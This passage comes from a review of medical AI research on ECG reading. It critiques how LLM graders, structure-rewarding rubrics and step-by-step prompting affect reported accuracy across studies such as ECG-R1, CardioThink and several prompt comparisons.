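DeepSeek's grading prompt contains the rubric, the model's reading and the reference interpretation, but no image, signal or measurements. If a reading gives a PR interval of 160 ms and the reference doesn't mention the PR interval, DeepSeek cannot check it. "ECG feature grounding" therefore measures whether a reading names specific features and links them to diagnoses, and an invented feature can earn the same marks as a real one. When Oh and colleagues instead compared each step with the signal, models rarely completed a whole chain correctly.

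The largest gain in the table, 20.53 points, is in clinical diagnostic fidelity. The grading prompt calls this measure "RealisticDiagnosticProcess". It awards 80 points if the analysis "follows a structured clinical approach", 100 if it also considers all relevant clinical factors, and 0 if it "lacks structured clinical reasoning". No level requires the findings or the diagnosis to be right. A model that always writes six headed steps in clinical order will collect most of these marks whatever it puts under the headings, so part of the gain is built into the measure. (Jin and colleagues didn't devise the rubric for this purpose. It largely follows the one that GEM's creators used.)

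This problem affects diagnosis accuracy less, because a correct diagnosis counts even with poor support. But accuracy does depend on how the grader divides a reading into separate diagnoses. Jin and colleagues show this by comparing two graders, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For one recording, GPT-4o divided the reading into two items and gave them 2 points and 1 point. Both count as correct, so the reading scores 100%. DeepSeek divided the same reading into four items. It gave 2 points for the rhythm together with a first-degree block, and 0 each for an inferior infarct, lateral ischaemia and disease of the left main coronary artery, so the reading scores 25%.

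Jin and colleagues argue that GPT-4o is too lenient because it lets a correct heart rate or rhythm make up for a missed infarction. In another example, a model called an ECG normal although the reference listed signs of possible ischaemia or infarction. GPT-4o wrote that the model's reading mostly agreed on the rhythm but missed key findings, while DeepSeek called the conclusion incorrect.

DeepSeek looks like the more careful grader in these examples, but it isn't consistent either. In the reading that scored 25%, it counted the rhythm and the block as one item. For a different recording, it counted a slow rhythm and a first-degree block separately. If it had counted them separately in the first reading too, the score would have been 40%. Jin and colleagues call DeepSeek's grading "far superior" based on three examples, and they don't report how closely either grader agrees with cardiologists.

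DeepSeek also wrote the training traces, selected the phrases that earned rewards during reinforcement learning, and graded the results. ECG-R1 learned to write like DeepSeek, and a language model may well give higher grades to text that resembles its own.

### What changed with a different grader

As an independent check, Jin and colleagues had GLM-5, an open model from another developer, regrade the outputs with the same rubric. They conclude that the overall trend is the same, which is fair for most measures but not all.

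| Measure | GEM, graded by DeepSeek | ECG-R1, graded by DeepSeek | GEM, graded by GLM-5 | ECG-R1, graded by GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy | 74.70 | 80.29 | 78.99 | 83.29 |
| Clinical diagnostic fidelity | 62.90 | 84.20 | 71.25 | 88.90 |
| Analysis completeness | 4.25 | 6.51 | 4.05 | 4.18 |
| Lead evidence validity | 4.41 | 5.81 | 4.87 | 4.66 |

These figures are for ECG-R1 after reinforcement learning. Its advantage over GEM in diagnosis accuracy shrinks from 5.6 points to 4.3, its advantage in completeness nearly disappears, and GEM scores higher on lead evidence. Before reinforcement learning, ECG-R1's completeness score from GLM-5 was 3.99, slightly below GEM's.

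DeepSeek's bias toward its own style could explain the drop in completeness, but so could GLM-5 giving less credit for long lists of findings. GPT-5.1 and the unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B, on which ECG-R1 is based, were not trained on these traces, yet they also lost roughly 30% to 40% of their completeness points when GLM-5 replaced DeepSeek as grader. Either way, the claim that ECG-R1's readings cover 50% more than GEM's depends on the grader.

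GLM-5's "fidelity" scores were also only loosely related to correctness. It gave MiMo-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, a 45 and PULSE a 47, although MiMo-VL-7B got 14% of its diagnoses right and PULSE got 71%.

Adding GLM-5 as a second grader doesn't fix the rubric, which still rewards structure, and GLM-5 had no access to the ECGs either. Jin and colleagues didn't have GLM-5 grade the version trained on GEM's explanations, so the controlled comparison relies only on DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek gave that version and GEM nearly identical scores, so a regrade by GLM-5 would probably have left an accuracy gain of about 4 points.

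Other ECG projects have similar problems. Velingker and colleagues had GPT-5 grade CAMEL's reports using GEM's criteria for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Selivanov and colleagues used a simpler rubric for ECG-LLM, which gave 0 to 2 points each for correctness, completeness and specificity and did not reward a clinical-looking structure. But their grader, GPT-OSS-20B, also compared each report with a reference diagnosis rather than with the ECG.

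### Benchmarks with fixed labels

When the answer is a label, software can grade it by comparing it with the stored label, so no model grader is needed. ECG-Bench, a group of tests that Liu and colleagues released with PULSE, is graded this way. In three of its five datasets, the model must give every label that applies, and Jin and colleagues report F1 for these. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of the correct diagnoses that it finds).

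| Dataset | Measure | PULSE | GEM | ECG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSN | Accuracy | 85.2 | 86.2 | 90.4 |
| G12EC | Accuracy | 78.2 | 80.5 | 84.5 |
| CODE-15% | F1 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| PTB-XL, broad classes | F1 | 74.8 | 75.8 | 73.7 |
| CPSC 2018 | F1 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 51.2 |

ECG-R1 beats GEM by about 4 points on CSN and G12EC, which Velingker and colleagues describe as multiple-choice tests. It matches GEM on CODE-15% and trails both GEM and PULSE on PTB-XL and CPSC 2018. Jin and colleagues call the gaps on the datasets other than CSN and G12EC "marginal", which is reasonable for PTB-XL but not for CPSC 2018, where the gap is nearly 10 points.

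So ECG-R1 leads consistently when models grade the answers, but not when the answers are scored against fixed labels. This doesn't prove that the protocol failed to help, since the models in this table also differ in architecture and reinforcement learning. ECG-R1 may also answer the short benchmark questions directly, without using the protocol, because short examples far outnumbered the traces in its training.

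### Rewarding the steps

Reinforcement learning raised ECG-R1's diagnosis accuracy from 79.33 to 80.29. When Jin and colleagues ran this stage without the evidence score, the part of the reward given for using DeepSeek's key phrases in each step, accuracy was 79.96. Rewarding the steps therefore added 0.33 points, far too little to distinguish from chance on a test of this size.

When training rewarded ECG-R1 only for format and diagnosis, its readings got shorter. The completeness score fell from 6.36 to 5.94 and the lead evidence score fell from 5.53 to 4.72, while accuracy rose slightly. This suggests that much of the lost text wasn't needed for the answer.

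Adding the evidence score raised completeness to 6.51 and lead evidence to 5.81. These gains are unsurprising because DeepSeek both wrote the rewarded phrases and did the grading. GLM-5 graded ECG-R1 almost the same before and after reinforcement learning, with accuracy going from 83.07 to 83.29 and evidence-based reasoning from 81.06 to 81.02.

A training choice unrelated to reasoning had a larger effect. When Jin and colleagues stopped withholding the image or the signal during training, ECG-R1 scored 81.99 with both inputs, 1.7 points higher than the finished model. But with only the signal, its accuracy fell to 36.77, compared with 77.91 for the finished model. Losing 1.7 points for that robustness seems worthwhile, but the loss is larger than the total gain from reinforcement learning.

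### Training with and without a trace

In *Reasoning Before Diagnosis*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison missing from the ECG-R1 paper by training a model, CardioThink, on the same data with and without reasoning traces. CardioThink combines a seven-billion-parameter language model with an encoder for the raw signal. In its full form, it writes four short sections on rhythm, conduction, wave shape and overall impression before giving its labels.

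The test uses PTB-XL recordings with 23 diagnostic categories. Software scores the final labels, so the style of the trace can't earn any marks.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.93 | 62.56 | 63.24 |
| Free-form trace, then labels | 64.51 | 62.20 | 63.33 |
| Four-part trace, then labels | 66.18 | 62.16 | 64.11 |
| Four-part trace plus reinforcement learning | 69.50 | 64.73 | 67.03 |

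Training on free-form traces made almost no difference. Training on the four-part sequence raised F1 by 0.87 points over direct answering. The gain came entirely from higher precision, as the model gave fewer wrong diagnoses. Recall fell slightly because it missed more of the correct ones. This pattern is at least consistent with the printed readings from GEM and ECG-R1.

Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning "consistently improves performance over direct prediction", but a 0.87-point difference is small for a test set of about 2,200 recordings, and they give no margins of error. Their reinforcement learning results also suggest that differences of this size mean little. The full reward has two parts, one for following the four-part format and one for the overlap between the predicted and correct labels. Rewarding only the labels lowered F1 from 64.11 to 63.73, even though that reward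 targets correct diagnoses. Rewarding only the format, which carries no information about the diagnosis, raised it to 64.74.

The full reward reached 67.03, which is harder to dismiss. Better structure can't easily explain this result, because the model already scored 98 out of 100 for following the format before reinforcement learning began. Wu and colleagues didn't give the labels-only model any reinforcement learning, and it might have improved just as much from the extra training. Comparing 67.03 with the labels-only model's 63.24 therefore mixes the effect of the trace with the effect of an additional training stage.

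Better traces might have helped more. ECG-Chat-13B, an earlier ECG model that scores an F1 of only 36 on this same test, wrote the original analyses. Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose language model, then sorted them into the four parts under instructions not to add anything. If the conduction part came out as "None", a script changed it to "No conduction abnormalities identified", so an omission by ECG-Chat could become a negative finding. Traces may also help more when labelled ECGs are scarce, but Wu and colleagues tested smaller training sets only with the four-part version.

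One of the printed cases suggests that CardioThink's labels don't always come from its reasoning trace and can come from the signal some other way. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly labelled a recording as an anterior infarction with a fascicular block (a block in one part of the left bundle branch), even though its reasoning trace missed the conduction problem and wrongly reported a prolonged QT interval.

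Unlike Jin and colleagues, Wu and colleagues checked their model grader against people. GPT-4o graded all the traces, and three medical experts graded a random tenth of those from the finished model. Their average scores were very close. For whether the trace put its findings in the right place, GPT-4o averaged 63.18 out of 100 and the experts 62.90. Their scores for individual traces also agreed fairly well. This is decent evidence that a model grader can stand in for experts on this kind of rubric. But the experts didn't grade traces from before reinforcement learning, so they couldn't confirm the improvement of about 2 points that GPT-4o found on this measure.

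The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 22.73 points over other models. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because those models differ from CardioThink in much more than the reasoning trace. Some of the comparison figures also look unreliable. For MERL, an ECG model that predicts labels without text, the paper reports an F1 of 51.78 on PTB-XL's rhythm task with precision and recall both at 47.15, but F1 can't be higher than both.

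Other ECG projects train on reasoning traces without testing whether this raises accuracy. For example, *OpenTSLM* (2025) describes a collection of 240,000 ECG questions. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each one after being given a plot and the correct answer. The paper's central experiment compares two ways of feeding the signal into a language model, and both versions train on the reasoning traces.

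### T-wave inversion and a stronger reference

*Differentiating Ischemic From Nonischemic T-Wave Inversion Using a Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is also called ECG-R1 but is unrelated to the one by Jin and colleagues. It was built to answer a single yes-or-no question, whether inverted T waves are due to a shortage of blood to the heart (ischaemia). Inverted T waves have many other causes, some harmless, and they indicate ischaemia only about half the time, according to an estimate that Cheng and colleagues cite.

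The study's main strength is that its reference diagnoses do not depend on anyone's reading of the ECG, unlike the stored reports behind most ECG datasets. Every patient had undergone coronary angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the heart's arteries and take X-rays, and a narrowing of at least 50% counted as ischaemic. Relying on angiography limits the study to patients whom doctors considered worth sending for the procedure.

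Cheng and colleagues collected 12,917 cases from one Shanghai hospital and 1,356 from a second hospital. They used 70% of the first hospital's cases for training and the rest for testing. Their small, two-billion-parameter model receives an ECG image and clinical text, such as the patient's history or a cardiologist's first impression. It writes a free-form reasoning trace and then answers yes or no. During reinforcement learning, it gets one point for the right format and one for the right answer.

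| Model | Accuracy, first hospital (%) | Accuracy, second hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only, no trace (best of two) | 62.21 | 57.25 |
| Same base model, imitating traces | 68.52 | 61.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.21 | 72.93 |

The advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation is large, particularly at the second hospital. But both models write traces, so this comparison is about how to train a model that reasons. GPT-4o wrote the traces for the imitation version from the clinical findings and the angiography result, and clinicians then checked them. The paper is unclear about which version of the model reinforcement learning started from. It describes the method as a replacement for imitation, but later says that training kept the model close to a reference version that had learned from the checked traces. If reinforcement learning started from that version, the resulting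 model had more training than the imitation model.

The only trained models without traces are the image-only classifiers. They also lack the clinical text, which alone could account for their 13-point deficit at the first hospital. A model that relied heavily on a cardiologist's written impression would also beat an image-only classifier, so the gap can't show that Cheng and colleagues' model avoids shortcuts in the wording, although they interpret it that way. They could have tested for shortcuts with a text-only model, and tested the value of the trace with a model that received both inputs but answered yes or no directly.

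The mix of errors also changed with the gain. Sensitivity, the share of ischaemic cases the model catches, rose from 64% with imitation to 83%. Specificity, the share of non-ischaemic cases it correctly clears, fell from 73% to 68%. Cheng and colleagues call this a deliberate trade-off for a triage tool, but the reward they describe gives one point for either a correct yes or a correct no, so it does not favour sensitivity.

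The reward also does not depend on the content of the trace. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could therefore learn to write plausible but medically flawed reasoning while still answering correctly. To check, they had two cardiologists review 100 traces without seeing the correct answers or the model's predictions. The cardiologists judged that 88% of the traces provided a sound clinical basis for the diagnosis.

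That pass rate is good, but it is higher than the model's accuracy. Only 12 of the 100 traces failed the review. If the sample was typical, about 25 of the answers were wrong, so at least about 13 wrong answers had reasoning that cardiologists approved. This may be unavoidable with inverted T waves, since the same finding can reasonably support either conclusion. But when the answer was wrong, a cardiologist checking the reasoning would often have had no warning.

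## Prompting comparisons: step-by-step reasoning against direct answers

Researchers can also test step-by-step reasoning without training a model. They give an already trained model the same image and question twice, once asking it to reason first and once asking only for the answer. The model is the same both times, so differences in training or architecture can't explain the result. In the broadest medical test of this kind, which used X-rays, scans and microscope slides rather than ECGs, reasoning lowered accuracy. Several ECG studies have also used structured prompts, but they provide much weaker evidence about reasoning than their descriptions suggest.

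### Seven models, two prompts

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, tested two medical models (Lingshu and Hulu-Med) and five general-purpose models on five sets of questions about medical images. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who built CardioThink.) The direct-answer prompt was "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." The reasoning prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The researchers averaged each score over three runs.

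| Model | Direct answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43 | 59.10 | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17 | 58.19 | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B | 70.41 | 61.87 | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 76.42 | 62.09 | −14.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13 | 67.04 | −5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47 | 46.22 | −4.25 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.41 | 57.02 | −1.39 |

Step-by-step reasoning lowered every model's average score and lowered the score in 34 of the 35 pairings of a model with a collection. The exception was InternVL3 on pathology slides, where the two prompts scored almost the same.

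The loss varies a lot between collections. More than half of Gemini's drop comes from PMC-VQA, a collection of figures from medical papers, where its score fell from 55.48 to 41.25. Without that collection, Gemini would have lost less than 3 points. Hulu-Med lost 24 points on the radiology questions in SLAKE but only 5 on OmniMedVQA, which covers many kinds of images.

Asking for reasoning doesn't harm these models on every task. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on five sets of non-medical questions, including science diagrams and visual mathematics, and reasoning raised its accuracy on all five.

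### How an early misreading could spread

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to perception. In direct answering, the model goes from the question and the image vectors to an answer in one step:

P(answer | question, image)

In step-by-step reasoning, it first puts what the image shows into words and then continues from those words:

P(description | question, image) × P(reasoning and answer | question, image, description)

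A mistake in the description becomes part of the input for all the text the model generates after it. The model could in principle use the image vectors to correct the mistake, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models rely less on the image and more on their own text as the output gets longer.

Suppose an ECG shows 1 mm of ST elevation in leads II, III and aVF. The image vectors might carry only weak evidence of this, but enough to tip a direct answer towards infarction. A model that writes out its reasoning has to state whether ST elevation is present. If it writes "no significant ST elevation", it has replaced the weak evidence with a denial, from which a normal ECG is a sensible conclusion. A six-part reading protocol requires dozens of such statements before the diagnosis.

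There is some evidence that step-by-step ECG interpretations go wrong mainly in describing the recording. In *Assessing the performance of zero-shot visual question answering*, Seki, Kawazoe and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT Plus, running GPT-4, read 928 ECG images step by step in February 2024. It chose between normal, abnormal heartbeat, infarction and previous infarction, and got about 30% right. Cardiologists then compared its text with the recordings. Most errors were in its description of the recording, and the most common was omitting an abnormality. The cardiologists found few errors in its medical knowledge or in the logic leading from the stated findings to the answer.

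This fits the explanation, but ChatGPT didn't also answer the same questions directly, so the study can't show whether writing the description made its answers worse. The descriptions were also often wrong when the answer was right, so in those cases the early error did not carry through to the answer.

### Degrading the image

If step-by-step reasoning depends more on the image than direct answering does, a worse image should lower its accuracy more. Wu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 by gradually blurring the OmniMedVQA images. Accuracy fell steeply with reasoning and less steeply with direct answers. The same happened when they replaced the images with black rectangles or removed them.

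The direct answers stayed fairly accurate even without an image, so the models must have guessed some of them from the wording of the question. Wu and colleagues call this "pseudo-robustness". It complicates their main result, because direct answering's lead on ordinary images could come partly from better guessing rather than better use of the image.

The result of the missing-image test has another possible explanation. A model prompted to reason may report that there is no image and decline to answer, which scores zero, while a model told to reply with a single word or phrase will probably guess. Scores would then fall more steeply with reasoning, even if no misreading led to later errors in the text. This is less likely with mild blur, because the model still has an image to describe.

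### Supplying the findings

Wu and colleagues then helped four models with perception. For the SLAKE questions, they added the coordinates of a box around the relevant region and a stronger model's description of the image.

| Model | Direct, no help | Step by step, no help | Direct, with both | Step by step, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91 | 66.16 | 84.35 | 84.45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99 | 68.71 | 85.11 | 85.29 |
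| Lingshu-7B | 82.00 | 75.77 | 85.57 | 85.77 |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37 | 63.24 | 88.50 | 77.85 |

Providing correct boxes and descriptions raised scores more for step-by-step reasoning than for direct answers, as expected if the perception explanation is right. Incorrect boxes and descriptions badly lowered accuracy with reasoning.

For the first three models, reasoning now leads direct answers by 0.2 points or less, which is a tie, although Wu and colleagues describe it as a reversal. With better perception, reasoning no longer lowered the scores, but it showed no benefit either. The three models also finished within about 1.5 points of each other, although Lingshu had started about 10 points ahead of Qwen3-VL on direct answers. Perhaps the supplied description often contained the answer, and the models only had to find it there.

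Hulu-Med's direct answers were 87% correct without help, so it could evidently get most of what it needed from the question and the image. Yet even with a box and a description, its reasoning score was more than 10 points below its direct score. Wu and colleagues suggest that its direct answers draw on associations in medical language. If so, poor perception doesn't explain the whole gap.

Reasoning looks more helpful on harder questions. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 720 radiology teaching cases, with about eight images per case and a choice of five diagnoses. They removed questions that every model in a text-only panel could answer, which makes guessing from the wording less useful. Accuracy tended to rise with more reasoning, most clearly in the larger Qwen3.5 models, while the gains for smaller models were limited and unstable.

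Yao and colleagues also found that giving the model radiologists' findings for each image improved its final diagnosis, while giving it its own findings helped little or made the diagnosis worse. When they had 202 reasoning steps checked, 44 contained errors, and about three quarters of those involved misreading an image. So more reasoning can help with a complicated case, but mainly when the model has read the images correctly.

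### Other reasons for the lower scores

Wu and colleagues' two prompts also differ in the length of answer they allow. The direct prompt requires a word or phrase, the form of many stored answers, while the step-by-step prompt sets no limit. A model that reasons its way to "the lower lobe of the left lung" might lose marks if the stored answer is "left lung". Medical models have often been trained on short answers as well, so the step-by-step prompt may be less like their training data. This would help explain Hulu-Med's large drop. It explains Lingshu's less well, since Lingshu's score fell most on OmniMedVQA, whose questions are multiple-choice.

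A limit on output length can have the same effect. In *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a test of explaining medical images to patients, Qwen3.6-35B scored 61.5 without its thinking mode and 47.7 with it, partly because it used up its 1,024 tokens on reasoning before it reached the explanation. Wu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, so the limit probably affected their results much less.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) separates the effects of format and content more carefully, although it used questions about the positions of objects in non-medical images. One control replaced the model's reasoning with neutral text of the same length. When this text came in the same turn as the answer, it lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points because it changed which option letter the model tended to choose. Putting the text in a separate turn removed most of that effect, and all eight models then scored between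 2.3 points below and 0.7 points above their direct-answer scores. Real reasoning significantly lowered accuracy in six of the eight, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to lower accuracy separately from the format. But this result depends partly on one artificial set of depth questions. Without that set, three models lost accuracy and one gained.

In the same experiment, showing the image again after the reasoning recovered at most 0.8 points. The gain should have been larger if the problem were that the model stops using the image as it writes. More likely, the model continues to rely on what it has already written.

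*Think More or Look Again?* (2026) provides related evidence from brain MRI. The models received one type of scan, reasoned about it, and then received another type that could change their answer. When InternVL3.5-8B wrote nearly 2,900 tokens before the second scan, thinking did not improve on a short answer. With the scans in the other order, it wrote about half as much beforehand and reached 71.1% balanced accuracy, provided that a prompt told it to reconsider. This used about 12 times as many tokens as answering without thinking. The order of the scans changed along with the length of the reasoning, so length may not be the only cause of the difference.

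Step-by-step reasoning can also lower accuracy on text-only questions. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), MedGemma, Google's open medical model, answered 4,183 written medical questions. Step-by-step prompting turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. In one case, the model correctly identified organophosphate poisoning and named atropine as the antidote, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

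Misperception is therefore a good explanation for only part of the loss. The size of the loss for ECGs is also uncertain, because none of Wu and colleagues' five collections focuses on ECG reading. Small differences in height and timing matter a great deal in an ECG, which could make the perception problem worse. But ECG diagnosis depends on explicit thresholds more than many radiology questions do, and writing out the steps might help a model apply those thresholds.

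### Training on steps written by doctors

In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found large gains from step-by-step reasoning when they trained models on steps that doctors had written. The task was to classify slices of brain MRI scans as showing no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. Three doctors annotated about 12,000 slices by drawing boxes around the relevant regions, describing what was there, such as a shrunken hippocampus, and grading the changes on standard scales. The whole dataset took about 2,100 hours of expert work. A model trained on the annotations writes the box coordinates, the description and the grade before it gives the diagnosis.

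This is a fixed sequence like an ECG reading protocol, but it has better evidence behind it because the doctors looked at every image they described. DeepSeek generated ECG-R1's training traces without being given any images.

| Model | Trained on the diagnosis only (%) | Trained on all the steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ExGra-Med | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-Med | 46.8 | 55.7 |
| MedGemma | 45.9 | 59.4 |
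| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.5 | 55.0 |
| InternVL2.5 | 50.5 | 53.4 |

The three medical models gained 9 to 13.5 points, and the two general-purpose models gained less. Qwen2.5-VL's gain may not come from the steps, because Le-Duc and colleagues trained its step-by-step version for twice as many passes through the data and at a higher learning rate. They also trained models on steps written by GPT-4.1, which had seen both the image and the correct diagnosis. The medical models did 4 to 5 points better with the doctors' steps than with GPT-4.1's, so the quality of the steps seems to matter.

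The main weakness is that the test set's 1,542 slices come from only nine patients, an average of about 170 each. A model that switched from wrong to right on every slice from one average patient would gain 11 points, as much as ExGra-Med did. Gains in all five models are more convincing than a gain in one, but all five were tested on the same nine patients.

Le-Duc and colleagues then gave ExGra-Med some of the correct steps at test time. Correct boxes alone raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, but correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%, from 60.4% when the model generated both itself. Almost all of its mistakes must therefore arise when it describes the image, which agrees with Wu and colleagues. The 99% also suggests that the descriptions nearly state the diagnosis. For example, one begins "No atrophy", which is only a short step from "no dementia".

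Two further versions of ExGra-Med are harder to interpret. When Le-Duc and colleagues removed the boxes from the training text but kept the descriptions and grades, accuracy fell to 44.4%, 5 points lower than with training on the diagnosis alone. So here, too, written reasoning without a link to the image reduced accuracy. But when they kept the boxes and shuffled them between images, accuracy was 55.4%, 6 points higher than with the diagnosis alone.

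Le-Duc and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate boxes are critical. The drop from 60.4% to 55.4% supports that, but it doesn't explain why boxes from the wrong image should be so much better than none. With nine test patients, chance may be part of the reason. The normal version's boxes weren't very accurate either. Their overlap with the doctors' boxes averaged about a quarter of the total area the two covered.

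How the model receives the location also affects accuracy. When Le-Duc and colleagues supplied the correct regions, accuracy was 62% with text coordinates and 73% with the regions marked on the image. For an ECG, marking the image would be like highlighting the P wave in lead II instead of giving its position in words.

### Prompts for reading ECGs

In *On the Potential of Large Language Models*, Slim, Abbas and colleagues compared three prompts for detecting atrial fibrillation in images of PTB-XL recordings. They tested two open models released in 2024, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2-VL-7B. One prompt told the model to act as an experienced cardiologist, another to analyse the ECG step by step, and the third to state its confidence. On about 100 twelve-lead recordings of atrial fibrillation, Llama was right 94% of the time with the step-by-step prompt, 78% with the cardiologist prompt and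 83% with the confidence prompt.

That result doesn't show that written reasoning helps, because the step-by-step prompt doesn't allow any. It tells the model to fill in a form "without additional explanations". The form has four entries, with the diagnosis first, so the findings that follow (regularity, P waves and PR interval) can't have influenced it. The cardiologist prompt uses the same form. All three prompts are structured, and the study doesn't compare them with an unstructured one. The 16-point difference between the step-by-step and cardiologist prompts comes from a small change in wording, tested in a single run.

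The 94% is also less impressive than it sounds, because every recording in that test showed atrial fibrillation, so a model that always gave that diagnosis would score 100%. In a separate test, Llama had to decide whether recordings showed sinus rhythm, in which the heartbeat starts in its normal place. With the step-by-step prompt, it recognised sinus rhythm in only 36% of the recordings, although all of them showed it. Qwen did poorly on both tests and returned nothing for more than half of the twelve-lead images.

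Slim and colleagues then took 72 cases in which Llama had correctly diagnosed sinus rhythm and reported P waves, and asked it again about the P waves and their shape. It reported P waves again in only 28% of these cases. This suggests that the original entries often reflected the diagnosis rather than anything the model could reliably detect.

In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues (2026) used a prompt much closer to a reading protocol. They told the models to go through all twelve leads, describe the P, QRS and T waves in each, and avoid "pattern-matching shortcuts". The models then had to make nine determinations, covering rhythm, conduction, the QT interval, early beats, ST changes and axis. The 70 ECGs came from a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, and two physicians supplied the correct answers.

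Soubh and colleagues tested the six general-purpose models in July and August 2025 and report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A model that always answers "no" gets 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.1%, and ChatGPT-5 was best with 61.8%. No model found more than one of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation, or more than three of the 14 recordings with significant ST changes. ChatGPT-5 missed every case of atrial fibrillation, even though it typically took more than four and a half minutes to start answering.

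All six models received the same structured prompt, so these scores can't show whether it helped. Soubh and colleagues chose it because short prompts often produced incomplete answers in a pilot on 20 other ECGs, but they report no scores for the pilot.

In January 2026, Soubh and colleagues compared a short prompt, which asked for a concise impression of the ECG, with a longer lead-by-lead prompt on two ECG-specialised models. PULSE scored 69.2% with the short prompt and 64.4% with the long one, while ECG-Instruct-Llama scored 55.4% and 56.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test may also have put the long prompt at a disadvantage, because they limited the models' output to 512 tokens, which leaves little room to describe twelve leads and answer nine questions. PULSE's result therefore only weakly supports Wu and colleagues'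 findings.

Adding information to a prompt may matter more than asking for step-by-step reasoning. Soubh and colleagues cite work by Zeljkovic and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy on ECGs rose from 19% to 45% when it also received the patient's clinical details. However, the model may have used those details to guess the diagnosis without reading the ECG any better.

### Newer general-purpose models

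Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, tested five newer models in March 2026 on only 13 ECGs, running each ECG five times per model. They used one structured prompt, which asked for the heart rate and six judgements, each chosen from a fixed list of options. They did not test an unstructured prompt for comparison or require the models to explain their choices.

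| Model (March 2026) | Accuracy on six judgements (%) | Agreement between runs (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3 | 0.73 |

Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 75.6%, higher than any of the models. They did best at telling narrow QRS complexes from wide ones and worst on ST segments and T waves, where accuracy ranged from 20% to 41.5%. Even ChatGPT-5.3, the most accurate at estimating heart rate, was off by about 15 beats a minute on average.

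Kappa measures how often a model repeats its own answer, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude was the most consistent model and the least accurate, so it often repeated the same mistakes. ERNIE was slightly more accurate than the others, but its answers varied so much that one run does little to predict the next. This is a problem for any prompt comparison based on one run, including Slim and colleagues'.

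*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on real hospital material. Of the 13 tasks, the models did worst at reading ECG images, with an average score of 17.25 out of 100. The score combines the share of required findings that a model mentions with an overall quality rating, so it isn't the percentage of ECGs read correctly. They averaged 86.38 on organising written test results into a report. Li and colleagues did not compare prompts, but the contrast suggests that the models have much more trouble with the tracing than with medical text.

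More recent models may read ECGs better. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Sage-Med* (November 2026) includes GPT-6.2-Sol, but its main scores are averages over many kinds of medical image, not ECGs alone. Across the models it covers, larger size mostly improved performance on text, and turning on reasoning did not close the gap in reading images.

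## Stepwise examinations with measured answers

A score for the final answer doesn't show where a reading went wrong. A model that misses a bundle branch block may lack the criteria, may have them but misestimate the width of the QRS complex, or may estimate the width correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. Oh and colleagues designed ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark to distinguish these failures. The model first classifies a recording as showing a given diagnosis or not, then answers a chain of questions about the evidence. Software computes the correct answers from the recorded signal in advance.

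### Four questions for each finding

The examination has 6,443 cases, 3,084 from PTB-XL and 3,359 from MIMIC-IV-ECG. Each case pairs a recording with one of 17 diagnoses, and in slightly more than half of the cases the patient doesn't have the diagnosis.

Complete left bundle branch block is a good example of how a chain works. The left branch of the conduction system fails, so the impulse reaches the left ventricle late, by spreading through muscle from the right. The QRS complex becomes wide. It points mostly downwards in V1 and V2 and upwards in the leads that face the left side of the heart, often with a notch at the top. The examination divides this pattern into four findings, beginning with the wide QRS complex, and asks four questions about each:

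1. Which criterion should the reader check? The correct option is a prolonged QRS duration.
2. Is it present in this recording?
3. Where is it, and how large is it? The model picks the stretch of tracing that contains the QRS complex, then the range that its duration falls in. For some findings it also has to pick the lead.
4. Is the diagnosis settled? The model can answer yes, no, or that further findings are required. A right bundle branch block also widens the QRS complex, so here the correct answer is that further findings are required.

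The same questions follow for the deep S waves in V1 and V2, the upright QRS complex without Q waves in the left-facing leads, and the notch. For a patient with all four findings, the correct answer to the fourth question is "yes" only at the end. The model has to answer 19 questions in total, counting each part of the third question separately.

Oh and colleagues report four main measures:

- Initial accuracy is the share of cases in which the model gets the diagnosis right before any questions about evidence.
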